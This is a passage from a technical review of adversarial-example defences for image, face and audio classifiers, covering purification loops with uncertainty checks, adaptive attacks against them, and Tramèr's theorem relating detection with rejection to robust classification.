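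The attacker used to test the loop falls between these two cases. The substitute was trained on the classifier's labels from before the defence was added. This may make little difference on ordinary images, because purification rarely changes their labels. It would matter more if the attacker also queried the loop with altered images, since the attacker could then learn which changes the purifiers remove. The 2021 paper's third assumption permits such queries, as the attacker sees the final classification.

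An attacker might also guess that the defence uses a purifier and prepare images against a different purifier, as Wang and colleagues did with their lightweight diffusion model. Their attack took about as long as other adaptive attacks.

Many purifiers that later did much worse had also done well against unaware attackers. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, includes a test much like the loop's. AutoAttack images made on the bare classifier reduced that classifier's accuracy to zero, but DiffPure classified far more of them correctly than it did images from adaptive attacks. Later adaptive attacks have reduced DiffPure's accuracy well below the paper's figures.

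In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as an "absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying that case alone. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. They also say that critics should judge a defence under the conditions its designers claim it can handle. Theagarajan and Bhanu state their conditions openly, but the low accuracy on accepted faces is a problem even under those conditions.

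Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and if queries reveal nothing about it. Fresh random numbers, such as those ShieldNets draws for each image, can meet both conditions. Replacing the trained purifiers and the Bayesian network after a leak would be much harder, because the defender would have to train new models and set new thresholds.

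## Results against attackers who know part or all of the defence

Theagarajan and Bhanu tested on CIFAR-10 how much protection rem

ains if the purifiers or Bayesian network leak. They told the attacker about different parts of the loop and timed how long it took to make 50 successful adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was 0.1, and the attacker had two TITAN X graphics cards. As in the main tests, the attacker prepared each image on a substitute model and then sent it to the loop.

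| What the attacker knows | Time with IFGSM | Time with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | 38 hours | 34 hours |
| PixelDefend | 28 hours | 25 hours |
| MagNet | 19 hours | 17 hours |
| ShieldNets | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| MagNet and PixelDefend | 9.55 hours | 6.30 hours |
| PixelDefend and ShieldNets | 8.70 hours | 8.25 hours |
| MagNet and ShieldNets | 6.65 hours | 5.40 hours |
| The Bayesian network | 17 minutes | 10 minutes |
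| The Bayesian network, with one forced round of cleaning | 34 hours | 31 hours |
| The Bayesian network and all three purifiers | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes |

Knowing one purifier shortened the IFGSM attack by 26% to 63%, and knowing two shortened it by 75% to 83%. Knowing only the Bayesian network shortened it by more than 99%. An attacker who knew the whole defence needed about nine seconds per successful image.

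Knowing about ShieldNets saved the attacker the most time and knowing about PixelDefend the least, which fits the ablation results. Because ShieldNets draws its output at random, this fits less well with Theagarajan and Bhanu's argument that random purifiers make the loop slow to attack. They point out that an attacker facing a random system gets noisy gradients, so the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the remaining error. They call this exponentially slower than attacking a deterministic system, where the number would grow with the logarithm of 1/λ. For an error of 0.01, 1/λ is 100 and its logarithm is about 5. But an attacker only needs an image that crosses the boundary between two classes, not the best possible image.

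The test leaves out an attacker who knows all three purifiers but not the Bayesian network. This case is realistic because all three purifiers are published methods that an attacker could train on public pictures.

### Why the check is the weakest part

Because images that pass the first check skip cleaning, an attacker who keeps both uncertainty values low never has to deal with the purifiers. In the notation of the earlier sections, with $f$ for the classifier, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ within the budget that meets three conditions:

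$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \text{Aleatoric}(x+\delta) < T_1, \qquad \text{Epistemic}(x+\delta) < T_2$$

An attacker who has the Bayesian network can calculate both uncertainties for any image and follow their gradients. The network's random weight samples are only a small obstacle, since the attacker can average over several draws with EOT. The attacker still can't be sure that an image that fools the substitute will also fool the real classifier. The check may help the attacker here, because the Bayesian network learned from the protected classifier's labels, so an image that makes it confidently wrong has already fooled a second imitation of the classifier.

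Better purifiers would not help against images that pass the check. Knowing the purifiers still reduced the attack time from 17 minutes to 7.5, probably because some images fail the check and are then purified, which an attacker who knows the purifiers can also prepare for.

### One forced round of cleaning

Theagarajan and Bhanu noticed that the images that passed the check differed only slightly from the originals, and that one round of cleaning was enough to repair them. They therefore tried cleaning every input at least once, whatever its uncertainty. This raised the time needed by an attacker who knew only the Bayesian network from 17 minutes to 34 hours for IFGSM and from 10 minutes to 31 hours for PGD. Both of the longer times are about 90% of what an attacker with no knowledge needed.

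The repair adds fairly little computation. With three purifiers and ten weight samples, a clean image that passes after the forced round takes 14 model evaluations instead of 11, provided the system drops the first check, which no longer affects the outcome. But the purifiers now alter every clean image, which removes one of the main benefits of checking first.

It is less clear why the successful images were so close to the originals. Uncertainty usually rises with the size of the change, so a search for low uncertainty may stop early. However, the budget allowed changes of 26 levels, and the objective, as written in the paper, maximises the change within that budget. Feinman and colleagues had found that an attack which continues well past the class boundary can produce an image with lower uncertainty than the clean one. An attacker who expected a round of cleaning would look for images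 of that kind, which are further from the original and probably harder to repair. The forced round of cleaning defeated the images this attack produced, but other images might pass the uncertainty check and survive the cleaning.

Theagarajan and Bhanu report no time for the most important combination, in which the attacker knows the whole defence and every input goes through a forced round. This attacker would look for an image that meets the same three conditions after cleaning, using BPDA for any purifier without a useful gradient.

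The other results only set wide limits on the answer. Extra knowledge can't make an attack harder, because the attacker is free to ignore it, so the time should be no more than 34 hours for IFGSM and 31 for PGD. It should be no less than the 7.5 and 6 minutes the attacks took without forced cleaning, since the forced round removes the attacker's easiest route. Forced cleaning could therefore repair the defence almost completely or make hardly any difference. Results for other purifiers suggest the time is nearer the lower limit, because attacks computed through the purifier have usually done far more damage than attacks that ignored it.

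### Secrecy and query limits

Theagarajan and Bhanu reply that an attacker with full knowledge violates the assumptions behind the defence. They cite Ilyas and colleagues as showing that a defence is fairly easy to break once the attacker knows its details.

Keeping the Bayesian network secret protects the loop from the specific attack that took 17 minutes, because that attack requires access to the network. But the attacker in the paper's experiments already had most of what was needed to build a similar network. The attacker's substitute had the same basic design and training data as the Bayesian network, and the paper gives the training method and the rule for setting the thresholds.

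Such an attacker could train another Bayesian network, find images that pass its check and send them to the loop. Carlini and Wagner beat MagNet's hidden autoencoders in much the same way in 2017. A copy would be less reliable than the real network, so the attack would probably take longer than 17 minutes, but it might take much less than 38 hours. Theagarajan and Bhanu did not test this attack.

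The proposed query limits help most while the attacker is building a substitute. At 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need 300 days to collect the 300,000 answers that the defender used to imitate the face classifier, though several accounts would shorten this.

Limits are much less effective once the attacker has the models, because the attacker can then search for adversarial images on their own computer and send only the finished ones through the loop. To judge how low a limit would have to be, an operator would need to know how many images the attacker submitted to get 50 successes. The paper gives the hours taken but not this number.

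### What the hours leave out

Without the total number of submissions, readers also cannot calculate how often the attack failed or the loop's robust accuracy. Fifty successes might come from 60 images or from 6,000, and the loop would be far more robust in the second case.

The 38 hours are also hard to reconcile with the ablation study, where the loop with the same three purifiers misclassified about 22% of CIFAR-10 images under IFGSM at half this budget. The unprotected classifier gets about 5% of clean images wrong, so the attack and the cleaning together must have caused errors on at least 17% of images. At that rate, an attacker would need about 290 images for 50 successes. The loop would reject some images, but if the uncertainty values follow a bell curve, this would raise the number needed to about 1,800 at most.

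Even with 1,800 images, 38 hours is more than a minute per image, and IFGSM needs very little computation. PGD, which normally takes more computation per image, was faster in every row but one. So most of the time probably went to something other than calculating the changes, perhaps running the slow PixelCNN purifiers or retrying the same few images. Theagarajan and Bhanu don't describe the procedure in enough detail to tell.

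If slow purifiers account for much of the attack time, the result partly measures how inefficient the defence is. Adding a ten-second delay before every answer would lengthen the attack further without making any image safer.

The attacker's equipment matters just as much. The test used two TITAN X cards, a model from the mid-2010s. Because an attacker can work on many images at once, 100 such cards could complete the longest attack, which used 76 card-hours, in about 46 minutes. An attacker may also need only one success, which took 46 minutes on average with the original two cards. That delay might deter someone who wants to mislabel thousands of products, but not someone who wants to get through a border gate.

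Theagarajan and Bhanu compare their 38 hours with earlier times for single purifiers: 10 hours on one card to make 100 IFGSM images against PixelDefend, and 27 hours on two cards to make 50 against ShieldNets. They don't say what the attackers knew in those tests. In their own test, the attacker who knew ShieldNets beat the whole loop in 14 hours, about half the time reported for ShieldNets alone. If the earlier attacker also knew ShieldNets, adding two purifiers and a check appears to have made the attack faster, which suggests that the times depend heavily on how each test was run.

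Robust accuracy has the advantage that a slow computer does not raise it. Another researcher can also repeat the test using a better attack with the same budget, and compare the results directly.

### Later systems that check before they clean

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined image-classifier defences that, like the loop, do extra computation on each input. None was significantly more robust than fixed models, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect. Researchers have since continued to combine detection with purification, using other signals in place of Bayesian uncertainty.

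Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, protect detectors that distinguish synthetic speech from real speech. The attacker starts with a synthetic recording and changes it slightly so that the detector accepts it as real. To check a recording $v$, the system uses a diffusion model to make a lightly cleaned copy $\hat v$, and compares the detector's scores for real speech:

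$$d(v) = s(v) - s(\hat v)$$

The method relies on adversarial changes being fragile, so light cleaning should greatly lower the score of an attacked recording but hardly affect an unaltered one. If the score drops by more than a threshold, the system cleans the recording strongly before passing it to the detector. Otherwise, the detector receives the original recording.

This test avoids two weaknesses of the loop. Its signal comes from the protected detector, so there is no second network that might disagree with the detector. Kayhan and Yan also set the threshold from unaltered recordings, which lets them control false alarms. The loop could not use this signal because its protected classifier gives no scores, so it could only check whether light cleaning changed the top class.

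In the first tests, the attacker had full access to the detector but didn't know about the check or the purifier. With the AASIST detector, the system flagged 93.0% of attacked recordings and 5.1% of unaltered ones. With RawGAT-ST, it flagged 94.4% and 2.1%. With a third detector, it flagged 90.0% of attacked recordings but also 23.9% of unaltered ones.

They also measured what the check contributes, which the tests of the loop did not. They used the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate at the setting where it accepts synthetic speech as often as it rejects real speech. When the system cleaned every recording strongly, AASIST's equal error rate was 24.40% under a PGD attack and 6.30% without an attack. Cleaning only the flagged recordings reduced these to 9.30% and 2.30%. Checking first is worthwhile against an unaware attacker, because recordings that are not cleaned keep the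 fine detail that the detector needs. A forced round of cleaning would lose this advantage.

Kayhan and Yan then attacked the detector, the check and the purifier together, using BPDA and EOT on 120 synthetic recordings.

| | AASIST | RawGAT-ST |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked recordings flagged, unaware attacker | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Attacked recordings flagged, adaptive attacker | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| Equal error rate under attack, no defence | 64.17% | 23.33% |
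| Equal error rate under adaptive attack, DiffPure on every recording | 26.67% | 14.17% |
| Equal error rate under adaptive attack, check and strong cleaning | 25.00% | 13.33% |

About two-thirds of the attacked recordings now passed the check. Their scores dropped by slightly less than the threshold, so the system never cleaned them strongly. The attacker bypassed the purifier in the same way as in the loop, although the signal was completely different. Kayhan and Yan call this the main failure of their system under adaptive attack.

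The defence still greatly reduced errors compared with no defence. But its advantage over DiffPure under attack amounts to only two recordings with AASIST and one with RawGAT-ST, since each recording accounts for 0.83 percentage points. On AASIST, rounding the sound values more coarsely gave a lower equal error rate of 16.67%.

A stronger attack might have lowered these results further. The attacker took only 20 steps, with eight random runs per step, and tried to raise the final score without a separate term for staying below the threshold. Tests with BPDA have also overstated the robustness of diffusion purifiers for images. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or runs could widen the gap between the two kinds of attacker. They suggest varying the strength of the light cleaning at random or using several strengths, so that the attacker would have to keep the score steady under all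 of them.

### A change of score in either direction

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, use a similar signal in systems that decide whether a recording comes from a particular person. Their purifier mixes learned noise into the recording, and they flag the recording if this changes the system's similarity score by a large amount in either direction.

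The detector caught 96.60% of attacked recordings at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean trials. The attacker knew the speaker-verification model but not the purifier. The purifier had trained on the same kind of attack against the same model, which made the test easier, though perhaps not by much, since a detector using ordinary random noise, which needs no training, caught 94.55%. Detection therefore seems to depend mostly on the fragility of the attacks, as in Kayhan and Yan's system.

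Bai and colleagues tested attacks computed through the purifier and the speaker-verification model together, then ran the same recordings again without the purifier. Without a defence, the ordinary attack raised the equal error rate from 1.25% for clean recordings to 69.35%. They did not test an attacker who tried to keep the score change small.

| Purifier | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker | Adaptive recordings, purifier removed |
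|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise, one step | 4.45% | 11.15% | 14.60% |
| Learned noise, two steps | 4.10% | 9.35% | 2.70% |
| AudioPure (diffusion) | 3.85% | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| Ordinary noise | 3.80% | 41.60% | 2.40% |

Ordinary noise and AudioPure protected almost equally well against an unaware attacker and distorted the recordings by almost the same amount. Against an adaptive attacker, the error rate with ordinary noise was four times that with AudioPure. Bai and colleagues had found that adding noise accounts for most of AudioPure's protection against unaware attackers. Removing the noise afterwards may give real extra protection against adaptive attackers, or it may only make the gradient harder to use, in which case a better attack would narrow the difference.

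The last column shows that many of the recordings made for the ordinary-noise defence worked only while the noise was present, so their scores must have changed considerably between the original and the purified version. A detector that looks for changes in either direction might catch them. To evade it, an attacker would have to fool the speaker-verification model both with and without the purifier. The similar error rates for one step of learned noise, 11.15% and 14.60%, suggest that this may be possible, but they don't show whether the same recordings caused the errors in both cases.

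### A signal from the purifier itself

The detector in *FlowPure* does not need a score from the protected classifier. One version of the purifier trains on pairs of an attacked image $x_0$ and its clean version $x_1$. It learns to predict the difference $x_1 - x_0$, which is the velocity along a straight path from $x_0$ to $x_1$. The initial velocity it predicts therefore estimates the correction the image needs. The detector compares the squared length of this velocity with a threshold.

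The detector was almost perfect against PGD and improved as the changes grew, but an earlier detector called BEYOND was generally better at finding the smaller changes made by the C&W attack. In these tests, the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the purifier, and the purifier had trained on the type of attack it faced. The size of the true correction helps explain the results. If an attack changes all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, the squared length of the correction is about 3, whereas for an unaltered image it is 0.

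The main detection tests do not include an attacker who tries to keep the velocity low. The purification tests show how much knowing the purifier helps an attacker. They include DiffHammer, an adaptive attack that uses exact gradients through a shortened version of the purifier. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged over ten submissions of each image, and the share of images that the system got right all ten times.

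| Purifier | Clean images | PGD, unaware attacker | DiffHammer, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.00% / 96.00% | 92.23% / 92.23% | 1.17% / 1.17% |
| FlowPure, random version | 89.60% / 74.59% | 88.81% / 72.79% | 43.12% / 21.87% |
| DiffPure | 89.99% / 73.69% | 89.10% / 72.25% | 40.64% / 17.70% |

The purifier trained on PGD had the highest accuracy when the attacker was unaware of it, but almost none when the attacker knew it. Anyone who chose a purifier using only the results against unaware attackers would have picked the one that does worst against an attacker who knows it.

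*FlowPure* concludes that none of the purifiers is practical against a fully informed attacker. It argues that research should concentrate on attackers who don't know about the purifier, because real attackers often do little more than probe a system. This is a newer form of the secrecy argument, with a more demanding test than the loop's, because the unaware attacker has the classifier's weights. The argument is reasonable as a claim about which attacks are common, but it helps an operator less in deciding what to do if someone guesses that the system contains a purifier, especially when the purifier's code is public.

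### Sending the same image again

The table also shows that an attacker can beat a random defence more often by submitting the same image repeatedly. DiffPure classified clean images correctly 89.99% of the time, but classified only 73.69% of them correctly on all ten submissions. PGD from an unaware attacker hardly changed either figure, so most of the gap between them came from the purifier's randomness. Some images were more prone to error than others, since only about 35% would have been classified correctly all ten times if every image had the same 10% chance of an error on each submission.

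Against DiffHammer, DiffPure's accuracy averaged 40.64% per attempt, but it fell to 17.70% when the attacker had ten attempts at each image and needed only one to succeed.

ShieldNets and the Bayesian network also make the purification loop random, but Theagarajan and Bhanu do not report results for repeated submissions. If the loop had a 10% chance of accepting a certain adversarial image and returning the wrong class, an attacker who submitted the image ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of three attempts would reduce that chance to 27%, so query limits are more useful here than against an attacker who only needs to submit one finished image.

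An operator could also calculate the random numbers from the image, so that identical images always get the same answer. The attacker could get around this by changing one pixel by one level before each attempt.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the application. A face-recognition gate can send a traveller to an officer after three failures. A car's camera photographs the same road sign many times as the car approaches, so an attacker who has altered the sign gets a new attempt with every frame.

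## Whether the option to reject makes the problem easier

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the option to reject an image gives a defence only a limited advantage. If computing time doesn't matter, a defence that can reject images and withstands attacks of a given size can be turned into one that always answers and withstands attacks half that size. Many researchers have treated detection as the easier task because it seems that a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

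### Robust risk with and without rejection

Robust risk is the share of images on which an attacker can succeed with the best possible change inside the budget. For a classifier $f$ that always answers, it is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat x) \neq y\}\right]$$

where $\hat x$ is the altered image and $d$ measures how far it is from the original $x$. With a per-pixel budget, $d$ is the largest change to any pixel. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, so a single harmful change is enough to make an image count as an error.

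A detector, in Tramèr's terms, is a classifier that can also return $\bot$, meaning "rejected". Its robust risk is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \ \text{or}\ f(\hat x) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

An image now counts as an error if the detector rejects or misclassifies the clean version, or if some permitted change makes it accept and misclassify the image. Counting rejected clean images as errors stops a system from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything.

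### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has robust risk β at distance ε. Tramèr shows how to build a classifier from it that never rejects, is at least as accurate on clean images, and has robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. It works like this:

1. Give the image to the detector. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's class.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's class.
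3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on a clean image $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most ε/2 to $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the class is right, because $\hat x$ is within ε of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search will find an input the detector accepts, because $x$ itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of $\hat x$.

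The search may return some other image $x'$ instead. By the triangle inequality, which holds that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within ε of the clean image. The detector never accepts a wrong answer in that range, so the class given to $x'$ must be right. For example, if ε is 26 levels, an attacker might raise a pixel from 100 to 113. The search then covers values from 100 to 126, all within 26 levels of the original.

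Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who gets anything else, such as 010, knows that something went wrong, and can detect up to two errors this way. The receiver can correct 010 to the nearest valid message, 000, but this is only reliable if there was a single error, half as many as the code can detect.

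The classifier is far too slow to use. Even if each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image could only stay the same or move by one level, the search would cover about $10^{1465}$ images. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers lack data. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the errors occur on new images, and nobody knows how to remove them with extra computation. He accepts that this evidence is not a proof.

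The theorem also carries limits on classifiers over to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues had shown that on some tasks any classifier with high clean accuracy must have high robust risk at some distance ε. A detector for the same task must then have high robust risk at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but 2ε is what follows from the theorem.)

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse starts from a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 and builds a detector with robust risk at most β at ε. The detector classifies the image, then searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one.

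Suppose this detector accepts an altered image $\hat x$ and gives it a wrong class. Then the classifier gives the same wrong class to every image within ε/2 of $\hat x$. That includes the image halfway between $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$, which is also within ε/2 of $x$, so the classifier was not robust on $x$ at ε/2.

The detector rejects every clean image that lies too close to a boundary between classes, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of 59% at 10 levels. The detector built from it would tolerate 20 levels but answer only 59% of clean images correctly.

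### The loop as an incomplete search

Ideally, cleaning a rejected image until it passes the check would mean searching the images near it for one that the detector accepts. The purification loop does a much smaller search. Each round produces one candidate, so the loop tries only three or four images before stopping, even if an acceptable one was close by.

The candidates may also be too far from the input. The proof requires the accepted image to be within ε/2 of the input, but the loop does not enforce this limit, and PixelDefend alone can exceed it in a single round.

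A more serious difference is that the theorem only carries over robustness that the detector already has. An attacker who knew the whole loop needed about nine seconds per successful image, so many images near a clean one must be both accepted by the detector and misclassified. With such a detector, a more thorough search could even do harm, because it would find some of those images and return their incorrect classes.

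### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published results were plausible. The theorem converts a claimed result for a detector at ε into one for a classifier at ε/2, which can be compared with years of results on heavily attacked classifiers. He applied this check to 14 detectors. Where a paper reported only false alarm and miss rates, he added both to the error rate on clean images to get an upper limit on the robust risk.

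For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had 5% clean errors, 20% false alarms and 19% misses on CIFAR-10, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The test allowed changes up to an L2 distance of 4, while the best classifier reached only 10% at a distance of 2. On handwritten digits, the detector's test allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could have replaced one digit with another, so the adaptive attack in that test must have been far from the strongest possible.

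These are the four claims for CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel budget:

| Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | at least 96% | 2 levels | 85% |
| 8 levels | at least 66% | 4 levels | 79% |
| 20 levels | at least 81% | 10 levels | 59% |
| 26 levels | at least 80% | 13 levels | 44% |

In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any known, usually by a wide margin. Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector was one of the closer cases: its claim implied 43% robustness, against 36% for the best known classifier. None of the 14 papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as covering every attack. Other researchers later broke a number of the detectors.

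The test works in one direction only. The detector in the second row passes it, but a modest claim can be wrong too.

### The same test for the loop

The purifiers, the uncertainty check and the protected classifier together form a detector in Tramèr's sense. With three purifiers, the loop scored 77.86% on CIFAR-10 under IFGSM at ε = 0.05, or about 13 levels. If that score were a robust accuracy with rejection, it would imply a classifier with 77.86% robust accuracy at half that perturbation size, 6.4 levels.

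The best classifier in 2021 had 79% accuracy at 4 levels and 59% at 10, and linear interpolation gives about 71% at 6.4. The loop's implied classifier would have beaten that estimate by about 7 points, without adversarial training.

Newer classifiers have narrowed the gap. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8 levels. The best had 65.87% in late 2020. A later copy of what appears to be the same ranking, in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists a 2023 classifier first with 71.07%, and there may be better ones by now. That classifier had 93.27% accuracy on clean images. Linear interpolation between its two accuracies gives about 76% at 6.4 levels, which is close to the loop's figure. But its training used 50 million additional synthetic images.

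The loop's results at ε = 0.1 are harder to believe as worst-case claims. Its lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy in the query-attack tests was 56.73%, while the best classifier of 2021 had 44% at half that budget, or about 13 levels. Even 56.73% overstates the defence's worst-case accuracy, because under robust risk the attacker can choose the most effective change for each image, whereas that test used one attack for all of them.

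These conversions are rough because Theagarajan and Bhanu don't explain how rejected images count towards the accuracy they report, and because the definition also requires the loop to accept and correctly classify the clean version of each image.

The theorem does not rule out the same figures for transfer attacks. Its proof needs a detector that is reliable on every image within ε, because the search might return any of them. A test with transferred images covers only the few that a substitute model produced. High accuracy on those is not unusual, as Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests showed.

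The 77.86% makes sense only as a result about attackers who cannot see the defence. Theagarajan and Bhanu present it that way, and they call this assumption about attackers a strong one. For attackers who can see the defence, the attack times that Theagarajan and Bhanu report are more direct evidence than any comparison of accuracies.

The theorem doesn't apply to every kind of attack either. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of a sticker doesn't obey it, because two small stickers at opposite corners of a road sign can't be covered by one sticker of twice the size.

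### What a factor of two is worth in practice

The theorem ignores computing time, which matters to an operator. Certified defences, which come with a proof covering every change within the budget, show why. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector had a certified robust accuracy of 37% at 8 levels on CIFAR-10. The best comparable classifier had 39% at 4 levels, so the converse already implied that a detector could reach 39% at 8 levels, but that detector would be far too slow. The certified detector comes within two points of that figure and runs efficiently. At 16 levels it had 32%, compared with the classifier's 33% at 8 levels.

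Some certified classifiers have rejection built in. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and abstains if the most common class isn't far enough ahead for a proof. *Robust Privacy* (2026) counts these abstentions when it measures certified guarantees, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantees. But when it tests how well the method stops privacy attacks, it makes the classifier always return a label. Otherwise an attack could fail just because the classifier abstained, which it does more often on difficult tasks.

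### Predicting which answers are wrong

A rejection rule can be designed to reject wrong answers instead of adversarial inputs. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that adversarially trained classifiers get more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images right. Rejecting every attacked image would discard these correct answers.

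They measure confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives to its chosen class, and true confidence, which is the probability it gives to the correct class. The two are equal when the answer is right. When the answer is wrong and confidence is above 50%, true confidence must be below 50%. True confidence therefore perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones among images with confidence above 50%.

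Calculating true confidence requires the missing label, so they train a second output $A(x)$, between 0 and 1, to correct the confidence:

$$\text{rectified confidence} = \text{confidence} \times A(x)$$

Ideally, $A(x)$ equals the true confidence divided by the confidence, a ratio that is 1 for a right answer. If $A(x)$ is within $\xi/2$ of this ratio and the confidence is above $1/(2-\xi)$, the rectified confidence is above 50% for every right answer and below 50% for every wrong one.

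With $\xi = 0.1$, the confidence threshold is 52.6%. If a wrong answer has 80% confidence, the correct class has a probability of at most 20%. The ideal $A(x)$ is then at most 0.25 and the learned one at most 0.30, so the rectified confidence is at most 24%. For a right answer with the same confidence, the rectified confidence is at least 76%.

The difficulty is now keeping $A(x)$ accurate on attacked images. Pang and colleagues reply to the hardness argument by comparing this task to classification with $2/\xi$ classes, or 20 for $\xi = 0.1$. They estimate from typical accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that 70% to 90% of test images would meet the condition. But those accuracies are for clean images. For accuracy throughout the attacker's budget, they refer to the performance of certified classifiers, which brings back the problem they were trying to avoid. They also acknowledge that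 the guarantee covers only some inputs, about half of the adversarial images in one experiment.

Their results on CIFAR-10 show how much a rejection rule could in principle improve accuracy. Under a 10-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained classifier classified 53.58% of images correctly. The other rows give accuracy on the accepted images, with each threshold set to reject at most 5% of correct answers.

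| Rejection rule | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|
| None | 53.58% |
| Low confidence | 57.23% |
| Low rectified confidence | 58.39% |
| Low true confidence (needs the label) | 88.75% |

With thresholds that rejected exactly 5% of right answers, rejecting on low confidence caught about 18% of wrong answers, and rejecting on low true confidence caught about 86%. The learned correction closed very little of that gap.

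### Rejecting images near a boundary

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these systems with attacks aimed at both the answer and the rejection rule. At 8 levels on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with rejection was 48.8% using rectified confidence and 50.0% using plain confidence. With 1,000 test images, that difference is too small to matter.

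Chen and colleagues' defence is a practical version of Tramèr's converse. It runs a short PGD search around each input and rejects the input if the search finds a different class within about 1.4 levels. To be accepted, an adversarial image must be more than 1.4 levels past the boundary, so an attacker with a budget of 8 levels has 6.6 left to reach the boundary. This raised robust accuracy with rejection to 57.1%. A radius of 4 levels would match the converse exactly, but it would reject many more clean images. They chose the smaller radius so that the system would reject about 5% of the clean images it classified correctly.

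Rejection helps most when many images are only just within the attacker's reach. Suppose the classifier is right on every clean image, every clean image is at least 6 levels from the boundary, and the system rejects anything within 2 levels of it. An attack of 8 levels moves an image at most 2 levels past the boundary, so the system rejects any image that crosses it. Without rejection, the same attack would cause an error on every image between 6 and 8 levels from the boundary. A change of less than 4 levels leaves every image more than 2 levels from the boundary on the correct side, so the system still answers correctly.

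### When rejection has a cost

Tramèr's definition doesn't count rejecting an attacked image as an error, so it ignores attackers who only want the system to refuse. Chen and colleagues count a rejection as an error if the attacker's change to the image was smaller than a chosen fraction α of the budget. Setting α to 0 gives Tramèr's measure, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust risk, with every rejection counted as an error.

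The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on a defence. On handwritten digits, a defence called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.50% at a budget of 0.4. But an attacker could make it reject 99.30% of the test images by changing pixel values by 0.02 or less (about 5 levels on a 0–255 scale), a weakness the usual measure does not capture.

Other applications need the opposite balance. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) studies learners that face a sequence of inputs chosen by an adversary. The aim is to misclassify nothing while limiting the number of abstentions.

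A more robust classifier is not necessarily better at abstaining when it would be wrong. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found only a weak link between robust accuracy and how well uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. Under AutoAttack at 8 levels, classifiers trained with three strong methods could answer only 18%, 23% and 26% of inputs while keeping the risk of error at 5%. Many wrong answers were confident, so an uncertainty threshold did not catch them.

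Sournac and colleagues propose training the classifier to keep both its answer and its uncertainty stable under attack. Averaged over clean and attacked images, accuracy rose to 71.84%, from 70.29% for the best earlier method. A measure of how often the system accepts wrong answers, averaged over all rejection rates, fell from 7.68 to 6.52. The main tests used AutoAttack and PGD, which try to change the answer, so the improvement may be smaller against an attacker who also tries to lower the uncertainty.
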